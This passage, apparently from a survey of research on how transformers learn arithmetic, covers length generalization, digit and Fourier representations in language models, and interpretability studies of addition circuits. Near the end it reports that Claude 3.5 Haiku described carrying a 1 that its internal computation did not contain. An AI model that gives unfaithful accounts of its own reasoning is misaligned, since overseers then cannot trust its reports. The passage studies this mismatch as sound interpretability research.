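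McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. The method writes each number's digits in reverse order and labels them by counting from the start of that number, so the units digits of all the numbers share a label, as do the tens. The count starts anywhere from 1 to 100 during training and at 1 during testing. The range of starting points also limits how long a number the method can handle. A 20-digit number that starts at label 100 ends at 119, and its sum with another may need one more digit, so no label above 120 appears in training.

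Cho, Cha and colleagues independently developed a similar scheme (*Position Coupling*, 2024). It reverses the digits of the answer but not of the question, and pads the numbers with zeros to a fixed length. Digits in the same column share a label, and the first label is again chosen at random during training.

### From 20 digits to 100 and beyond

All three remedies extended addition well past the training lengths.

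| Scheme | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy on longer numbers | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | 40 digits | over 98% at 100 digits | best of 10 runs |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | up to 99% at 100 digits | average of 3 runs |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | over 95% at 200 digits | median of several runs |

The first row shows the result from Zhou, Alon and colleagues, who combined index hints with reversed digits and a more flexible position code. When Cho and colleagues tried index hints with simpler position codes, networks trained on 30 digits managed at most 50 and failed completely from 70. The Abacus networks could add numbers of up to 120 digits, the limit of their labels. Across lengths from 21 to 100 digits, they averaged 92.9% with a standard transformer and 99.1% with one that reuses its layers several times.

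In experiments by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, the length of numbers a model could handle grew faster than the length it was trained on. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not work on longer numbers. Models trained on up to 20 digits worked on up to 25, those trained on 30 worked on up to 45, and those trained on 40 worked on up to 100. With position coupling, training on up to 10 digits was enough to reach 70.

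However, the figure for index hints comes from the best of ten runs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting parameters. All ten were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. McLeish and colleagues report that it ranged from near perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Changing only the order of the training data had a similar effect, and accuracy on longer numbers also fluctuated during a single run. Weight decay reduced the variation slightly.

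So the architecture and training data didn't determine which method the network learned, and perfect accuracy on short numbers didn't predict accuracy on long ones. The best run shows that training can find a method that works on longer numbers, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. The averages and medians for the other two schemes are better evidence of reliability.

In the runs where the method worked on longer numbers, the remaining errors look like occasional slips. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had only one wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly along the number. When 98% of answers are correct, about one digit in 5,000 is wrong.

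### The short-program conjecture

For some tasks, a method learned on short inputs works on longer ones without any special labels. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks these are. They defined a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can compare all positions at once, as attention does, and transform each position separately, as an MLP does. It can't use loops. It can move to the next or previous position, but it can't calculate with positions, such as to find the middle of the question.

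One conjecture is that a transformer will probably work on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

If all the symbols in a list are different, a short program can copy it by finding the symbol it has just written in the original list and writing the next one. Networks trained on lists of up to 40 different symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. The program doesn't work on a list with only two symbols, because each occurs many times, and networks trained on such lists failed on longer ones. Digits repeat too, and index hints help by giving each column a label that occurs only once in each number.

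Plain addition has no known short program, because it requires calculating with positions. As the conjecture predicts, networks trained on plain addition did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. With index hints, a short program can write the answer starting from the units, but starting from the leading digit takes a much longer program. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested both orders on random sums and on sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000.

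| Order of the answer | Longer random sums | Longer sums with the longest carry chains |
|---|---|---|
| Units first | succeeds | most runs perfect at 50 digits after training on more than 40 |
| Leading digit first | succeeds | fails |
| Leading digit first, with carry chains of all lengths in training | succeeds | succeeds |

The networks in the second row learned to line up the columns at new lengths, but not to follow carry chains longer than those they had seen in training. The third row supports the condition about varied training data, because a program that looks only a few columns away can't fit examples with long chains.

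The conjecture therefore works well for addition, but it is hard to refute. It doesn't specify how short a program must be, and any failure can be explained by supposing that some shorter program fitted the training data. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large network with random parameters would at first mix many computations together. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues claim only that the existence of the program they wrote predicts success, not that a trained network contains it.

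Another approach is to loop the network, applying the same layers more times to longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies this to tasks, including addition, that need a short program repeated once for each symbol. Its looped networks generalized to longer inputs than the alternatives it tested. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes plain transformers as struggling with longer binary sums unless they receive index hints.

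### What later theory says about carries

Theorists have since replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a C-RASP program exists for a task that a machine with finitely many states can solve. In its experiments, networks still worked on inputs much longer than those they were trained on when a program existed, and their accuracy collapsed when none did.

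This theory's building blocks don't include the flip-flop, the kind of one-bit memory that carrying requires. This suggests that a transformer that writes the leading digit first will fail on long enough carry chains, even if it lines up the columns correctly. Writing the units digit first avoids the problem by breaking the chain into short steps. The success in the last row of the table doesn't contradict this, because the networks in that study worked on numbers at most about one and a half times as long as those they trained on.

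*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the theory's guarantees assume an idealised form of learning, in which networks trained on longer and longer inputs settle on a single algorithm. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general procedure can calculate how long the training examples must be. A computable bound exists for a restricted class of programs, but it is exponential. So we can't use the theory to determine whether training on 40-digit numbers is enough to learn a method that works on 400-digit ones.

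### Building in more of the procedure

*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2026) builds much more than position labels into its networks, giving every decimal place its own part of a vector. A transformer reads the digits of a number and produces a vector with 52 slots, one for each power of ten it can represent. A second network combines the vectors for two numbers into the vector for their sum, and a decoder writes out the result. Most of the training numbers had up to 12 digits on each side of the decimal point.

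Within these lengths, the system added essentially without error. When the result had a part longer than this but at most 25 digits in total, accuracy was 98.6%. It fell to about 60% for results of 26 to 30 digits, mainly because the system produced the wrong number of digits. When it only had to encode a number and write it out again, 98.6% of its errors were of this kind. Given the correct length, it reproduced 92.5% of the 26- to 30-digit numbers, compared with 54% without it. However, the system can't represent a power of ten for which it has no slot.

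When the encoder was trained only to reproduce numbers, the slots didn't hold the digits in a clean form, so the same multiplication network got only 29% to 44% of products right. The encoder learned to put the digits cleanly in the slots only when it was trained together with the arithmetic.

Sorting also has a well-known procedure that works at every length. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, first examined a standard network trained to imitate insertion sort, which moves each item left until it reaches its place. For half of the 64 test lists, the researchers could read the sorted list from the network's internal vectors after four steps, while insertion sort needed at least 14. The network was therefore not following the steps it had trained on.

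Their own network has to choose one of six fixed states for each item after every step, so it can't carry other information forward. After training only on lists of 16 items, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 items. But the researchers also supplied the result of each comparison, limited each item to exchanges with its neighbours, and trained the network on every intermediate state. Even with this help, the network still sorted no lists correctly at length 16 or longer without an extra training signal for when an item had reached its place.

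The longest correct additions come from a small network that isn't a transformer. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion trained it to imitate a hand-written program that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data showed every move for 225 decimal sums, with at most three digits per number. The researchers found no errors up to 2,450 digits, where they ran out of memory.

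The test covered ten random pairs at each length, along with all pairs of numbers made of a single repeated digit. It included the repeated digits because the Neural GPU, an earlier network, could add random binary numbers of 2,000 digits but failed on regular patterns only a few digits long. But repeated digits never produce a long carry chain in the sense used here, because every column has the same sum, and if that sum is 9, no carry ever starts. This probably matters little for a system that handles one column at a time, but the test doesn't confirm that.

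Wei's small multiplication network learned from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. It rounds its values after each step, so small errors can't build up. But rounding alone is not enough, because the transformers Wei tested on the same grid also used it and still failed.

### Has the network learned place value or been handed it?

Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to build the known structure of a task into a transformer. On one view, this means the network never learned place value. Reading a numeral requires working out which place each digit occupies, and with Abacus embeddings or position coupling, a program does this and labels the digits before the network receives the sum. Similar networks without the labels fail on longer numbers. The recurrent networks of Dawes and colleagues, which added ten-digit numbers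 after training on three-digit ones, also received their columns already aligned. On this view, the researchers supplied the place value and the networks learned only to add within columns, so the results are weak evidence about language models that read numbers without such labels.

The case for the networks is that they still have to learn that 7 + 5 = 12 and that the 1 belongs in the next column, because the labels provide neither fact. The count starts at a random number during training, so the same label can mark the units in one sum and the thousands in another. The network therefore has to learn a rule that works in any column, which is central to the school method. Children get similar help when they write one number under the other on squared paper.

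Cho and colleagues also found signs of such a rule inside a one-layer network. One attention head attends to the two digits of the column whose answer comes next. The other attends to the previous column's two digits and the answer digit already written there. In 555 + 448, the tens digits sum to 9 but the tens digit of the answer is 0, so a carry must have arrived and another must go on to the hundreds. These patterns closely match a solution that the researchers constructed by hand. They proved that it can add numbers of up to

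$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the length of the network's vectors. With $d = 64$, that is more than eight million digits. The evidence for the trained network consists of attention patterns, though, without the interventions that would show what it uses.

The second argument is convincing for addition, but addition requires less than place value. Since the same rule applies in every column, a network can add 478 and 356 without representing that the 7 is worth seventy. It only has to match the 7 with the 5. The labelled networks show that a transformer can learn the rest of the method from examples and apply it to numbers several times longer, but they don't show that it can find the columns in an ordinary numeral of unfamiliar length. The networks in *Extrapolation by Association* came closer to doing so, but only when they were also trained on a related task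 with longer numbers.

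## Where does decimal structure in language models come from?

Decimal digits show up in the internal representations of language models trained on ordinary text, and in the mistakes these models make. This happens even though nobody labels the digits for them and many of them read 478 as a single token.

### Mistakes in one digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals of at most three digits. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored numbers as quantities and added them slightly imprecisely, its wrong answers should be off by small amounts instead. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, a wrong answer of 823 or 633 is more typical than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit,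 often not the units digit.

The same model also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model comparing imprecise quantities would have done worst on the units and best on the hundreds.

Answers that are off by a power of ten, such as 10 or 100, suggest that the model handles digits separately at some point. They don't show how it stores a number, because a missed carry can cause the same errors.

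### Reading and changing a digit

Levy and Geva therefore looked for the digits in the model's internal activity. They placed the ten digits evenly around a circle and, for each decimal place, fitted a linear formula that predicts the digit's two coordinates from the vector at the number's last token. They fitted the formulas on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

The formulas got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. Mistral reads one digit per token, so its last token supplies only the units digit, and attention must have brought in the others. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was 67% and 72% in base 5 and at most 16% in the rest. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

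They then changed individual digits in the model's internal representation. Given "375 + 0 =", Llama normally answers 375. Flipping the signs of both coordinates of the tens digit moves it halfway around the circle, from 7 to 2, so the answer should become 325. Across all numbers below 1,000, this produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change based on a linear encoding of the value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

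So the digit circles do affect the model's output. But the researchers had to enlarge the reversed part 19-fold, and even then most answers were not exactly right. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also store the same number in other ways.

### Digits and whole values together

Levy and Geva contrast digits with whole values, but their test for whole values was hard to pass because neighbouring numbers on a circle with 2,000 positions are less than a fifth of a degree apart. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that combines waves of many lengths, much as the modular-addition networks combine several frequencies. In most of the models they tested, the probe recovered the exact value of number tokens from 0 to 999 almost perfectly, including tokens it had not been fitted on. It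 scored zero when they shuffled the vectors among the numbers.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this to numbers in ordinary sentences and to the models' later layers. They also compared the token vectors of eight models from three families and found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all of them. But the pattern has at least one exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of waves in OLMo 2 32B, which still got only 0.05% of its additions wrong.

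The digits and the size of numbers also both affect how models compare them. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers are. On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, and the number of digits one would have to change to turn one number into the other explained 21%. Together they explained 73%.

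### Finding a period in a list of numbers

To see how a Fourier transform finds such waves, suppose that we count how often each number from 0 to 19 appears in a short text. Both multiples of ten appear five times, 5 and 15 appear three times, and every other number appears once:

5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1

To measure the strength of a wave with period $T$, we multiply each of the $N$ entries $x_n$ by the height of a cosine wave at that place and add up the results. We do the same with a sine wave, then square and add the two totals:

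$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(\sum_n x_n \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)^2 + \left(\sum_n x_n \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)^2\right]$$

For $T = 2$, the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, and the sine is always 0. The counts for even numbers add up to 18 and those for odd numbers to 14, so the strength is $(18 - 14)^2 / 20 = 0.8$. Other periods give:

| Period | 20 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
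| Strength | 0 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

A token's vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. We can treat each entry as a separate list, with one value for each number, and add up the strengths across the lists.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took the Fourier transform of the number vectors in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found clear peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and similar peaks in other models. A wave of period 10 has the same height at 8, 18 and 478, so it groups numbers by their last digit.

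The peaks seemed to come from training on text. After further training on sums of two numbers up to 260, the text-trained GPT-2 XL was right 99.74% of the time. The same architecture trained only on the sums had no such peaks and reached 94.44%. The much smaller GPT-2 Small reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it token vectors from a text-trained model and kept them fixed.

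### The same peaks without a model

The toy list has peaks at the same periods as GPT-2 XL because people prefer round numbers. In *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used a search engine in December 2004 to count the web pages that contained each number up to 100,000. Numbers ending in 0 appeared on far more pages than others.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the GPT-2 study's researchers, examined how much the peaks reveal. It found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in all the text-trained systems it tested. These included transformers, recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. The raw frequencies of number tokens in the training text had the same peaks, with no model involved.

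They then tested whether a linear probe could sort the numbers from 0 to 999 by their remainder after division by $T$. For $T = 10$, that remainder is the last digit. Because guessing is easier with fewer groups, they rescaled the accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Multiplying this by 100 gives a score of 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect probe. A score of 85 for the last digit means the probe was right about 87% of the time. The table compares the raw frequencies with three networks, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text.

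| Source | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw number frequencies | chance | chance |

The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's vectors at all.

### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this. In the first part, they show that if the vectors for numbers have no strength at period 10 or its harmonics (the shorter periods 10/2, 10/3 and so on), the average vector is the same for all ten last digits, and no linear probe can identify the last digit better than chance. In this sense, a peak at one or more of these periods is necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit.

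That statement is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers are represented by the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers by 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but the sign alone sorts four of the six numbers correctly. Logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used to fit their linear probes, would still fail to separate the two groups.

The second part states that a peak is not sufficient. The proof gives each number $n$ a single value made of two parts, one for the last digit and one for the rest of the number:

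$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B \left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor$$

With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, 478 becomes 8 + 0.047 = 8.047. Every number below 1,000 that ends in 8 falls between 8 and 8.1, so a linear probe can read the last digit perfectly. With $B = 1$, 478 becomes 8 + 47 = 55, but so do nine other numbers, including 469 and 487, and all ten have different last digits. The thousand numbers take only 109 different values, and a probe can be right about only one number at each value, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, barely above chance.

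The strength at period 10 depends only on $A$, so it is the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance. Similarly, in the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other respects that the ten groups overlapped.

Adding the equivalent of a transformer's residual stream raised the LSTM's score to 39 for the last digit and 85 for whether the number was even or odd. The failure therefore came from the lack of this component rather than from recurrence.

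### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues changed one aspect of the transformer's training at a time to find out what makes the last digit readable. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, but some changes lowered the probe's score.

| Change to the training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
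| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | chance |

The words around a number matter, since the score fell to 29 when the numbers came from unrelated documents. Nearby numbers matter too, since hiding them reduced the score to 45. The experiment doesn't show which phrases help, but prices ending in 9 and rough estimates ending in 0 are plausible examples.

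The third row is the best evidence that decimal structure doesn't require calculation. This network was never shown two numbers together, so it can't have learned from written sums such as 478 + 356 = 834. Its representations still partly separate numbers by their last digits. Word2vec, another older method for computing word vectors, has no layers that could carry out an addition, and it scored 29 on the same text.

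Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how text alone can produce circles. They proved that if how often two months appear near each other depends only on the time between them, simple word vectors vary as waves over the year, which puts the months on a circle. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. For numbers, they assume that co-occurrence depends on the distance between two values. That assumption favours long waves and doesn't by itself explain a peak at 10.

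Some models represent remainders other than the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. In the networks of Fu and colleagues, remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 could be read only with near-chance accuracy. But a probe read the remainder after division by 3 almost perfectly from Llama 3 8B, and scored 84 for division by 7 in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. These remainders depend on all the digits, so a preference for round numbers can't explain them.

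The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, also affected the scores. The transformer scored 85 for the last digit with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent network, scored slightly higher with AdamW (80) than with Muon (77). With Muon, the transformer's score rose gradually throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

### Decimal structure from sums

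Calculation can produce the same structure, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. In 123478 + 234856 = 358334, the final tokens of the two numbers being added, 478 and 856, sum to 1,334, so the network must write 334 and carry 1. Producing each answer token is therefore like adding on a clock with 1,000 positions. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, waves with these periods repeat a whole number of times around the clock. With both optimizers, probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

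The result was different when both numbers and their sum were single tokens, as in 478 + 356 = 834. These sums never wrap around, so the examples fit addition modulo 1,111 as well as addition modulo 1,000 and do not favour a period of 10. Probe accuracy stayed near chance, and the waves that appeared varied with the optimizer and the random seed. The length of the numbers did not explain the difference, because on six-digit sums a network with three-digit tokens developed the decimal structure, while one with single tokens for most numbers did not.

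Given these results, the missing peaks in the earlier experiment, where GPT-2 XL was trained only on sums, don't show that decimal structure has to come from text. That model received each number as one token, and training on sums with numbers split into several tokens might also have produced the structure.

The number base determines which periods appear. Training on base-15 sums let probes read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance and the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies, as they did in the networks that added modulo 113. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits the last digit of a base-10 number into remainders after division by 2 and by 5. The last digit of a base-16 number can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

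Structure learned from text may also make addition easier to learn later. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their text models further on six- and nine-digit sums, the one first trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. But randomizing the numbers also removed everything else a model could learn about them from text, including their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a readable last digit.

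## Do language models add by an algorithm or by a collection of rules of thumb?

When a language model completes "36+59=" with a single token, it has one pass through its layers to combine the two numbers. Its vectors for the numbers contain their digits and rough size, but that doesn't explain how it adds them. Researchers who looked inside models reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Some found a loose collection of rules of thumb, others the clock method used by the modular-addition networks, and researchers at Anthropic found a rough estimate running alongside an exact calculation of the last digit.

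### Where the answer appears

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each question used one of the four arithmetic operations and had four tokens, as in "226−68=", and each answer was a single token. Most of the analysis used only questions that the model answered correctly.

They began with activation patching. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on another question, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38.

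In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP adds information to each number's vector. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from about halfway through the layers.

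To check this circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activity and computed its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S$ is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, and "none" means every component has its average output. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, averaged over the four operations. Its accuracy could be lower, because the right answer can score just below the top token. The circuit includes all the MLPs, so the result mainly shows that the model can do without most of its attention heads. Six heads were enough for addition, while multiplication needed 20.

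In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation are unique to it.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers up to 300. Many of the plots showed simple patterns, which they sorted into five types.

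| Type | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number in the question, or the answer, lies in an interval | the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | the first number leaves 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | a number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | the answer to an addition ends in 64 |
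| Equal numbers | the two numbers are the same | a subtraction neuron that raises the score of 0 |
| Several answers | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to a property of the answer often raise the scores of the matching number tokens directly. Those that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead. For 226 − 68, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons raise the score of 158 for other reasons, and the model outputs 158 because it ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", in which no single rule determines the answer.

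A program compared the questions that most strongly activated each neuron with the questions each rule predicts, and assigned the neuron to that rule's type if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The 91% figure depends on the threshold and on a long list of candidate rules that people drew up after looking at the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types reflect what people can recognise.

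### What happens without the rules

The ablations provide better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on questions to which the rule applied, and by less on other questions. In a second experiment, they removed neurons whose rules applied to each particular question. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 of the applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

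These experiments show that the model uses the neurons, but they don't show that it lacks an algorithm. The second experiment selects neurons partly based on the right answer. Removing neurons that support 158 should make 158 less likely even if earlier layers had computed the answer by an exact method.

The researchers also compared 50 questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the questions it got wrong, although the researchers had expected fewer. But the neurons whose rules applied raised the right answer's score slightly less in total on those questions. Some neurons stayed inactive on questions that fitted their rule, and others raised the right answer's score too little.

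To see whether the rules had replaced an earlier method, the researchers examined copies of Pythia saved at different stages of training. The rules accumulated gradually, and removing them was about equally damaging at every stage. Neurons that kept their rule until the end accounted, on average, for 79% of what the rules contributed at each stage. But the earliest copy they examined was saved after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Even the finished Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right in this format, so we may learn little from its history about how a model learns to add well.

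### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from the vectors that represent numbers instead of from neurons. They studied three models on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction before each sum, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

The vectors had the periodic structure found in other language models, as well as a component that grew steadily with the number. A point that circles while it rises traces a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a helix with four circles, in which nine quantities describe each number $a$:

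$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The researchers fitted a linear formula that turns these nine quantities into the model's full vector. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the spectrum. The researchers also chose a period of 100, partly because its signal was strong and partly because people count in tens.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with a different first number, then replacing that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the original number's vector. If the helix preserves the information the model uses to add, the score of the original answer should rise. The table shows the largest rise at any layer.

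| What replaced the first number's vector | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The complete original vector | 8.34 |
| The helix (nine quantities) | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also worked for numbers the researchers left out when fitting it, but not when they shuffled the numbers first. Removing the helix from the vectors did about as much damage as removing the vectors entirely. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these circles to get the numbers in a sum. For three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so the vectors contain more than the helix.

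### From two helices to a third

GPT-J, which has 28 layers, appears to add in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock method, in which a network adds angles.

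Here too, a small share of the neurons is enough for most sums. The model still got 80% right with about 1% of the neurons intact and the rest replaced by their averages. Replacing the inputs to those intact neurons with values from a formula made of lines and waves preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

The main gap is in the middle step, because the researchers could not show how the MLPs turn two helices into a third. They suspect the MLPs use the clock's trigonometric formulas, but they didn't find that calculation in the model. A network that looked up each sum in a table and then represented it like any other number would also end up with a helix for the sum, and the pizza method could produce one too.

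The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Replacing its last token's vector with a helix for the sum restored less of the right answer's score than the same replacement did in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums, may allow it to add by a different method.

### An estimate and a last digit

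In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that was built from millions of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then worked backwards from the answer, 95, to find which features had raised its score.

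They found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes. On the approximate route, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 together activate a feature for that pair of endings. This feature works like an entry in a table of single-digit sums, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. Combining the two routes gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

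The researchers tested this by changing features inside the model. When they reversed the features for the 6 at the end of 36, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. When they reversed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. So the two routes are at least partly separate, though the effect of a change isn't always predictable.

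The entries for pairs of digits also have a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a unit adds one quantity for the first number, $u(x)$, to one for the second, $v(y)$, and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. We might want it to detect every sum of 5. But

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

A unit that adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, and activates above a threshold, cannot detect a sum in one step. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four weights. The network first needs units for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, and later units can then collect all the combinations with the same last digit. The clock algorithm has the same difficulty because it must multiply quantities from the two numbers. Units for particular combinations might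 therefore supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, although nobody has shown this in GPT-J. Llama's gated neurons avoid this restriction because they multiply.

The tracing method replaces the MLPs with an imperfect substitute and takes the attention patterns as given. However, the researchers found the same types of feature, connected in similar ways, across the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

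### The model's own explanation

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The researchers found that the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5, but they found no carried 1 being added to 3 + 5.

A model's explanation of how it adds can differ from its actual method because it learns the two separately. It learns to explain addition from training text, which contains many explanations by people who carry. It learns to produce the right sum through other adjustments to its parameters, and nothing in training requires the two to agree. When a model gives an answer in one pass and then explains it, the explanation is therefore poor evidence of the method it used, even if the explanation describes a valid way to add and the answer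 is correct. Steps written before the answer are different, because the model can use them to produce the answer.

### The same kinds of neuron in Llama

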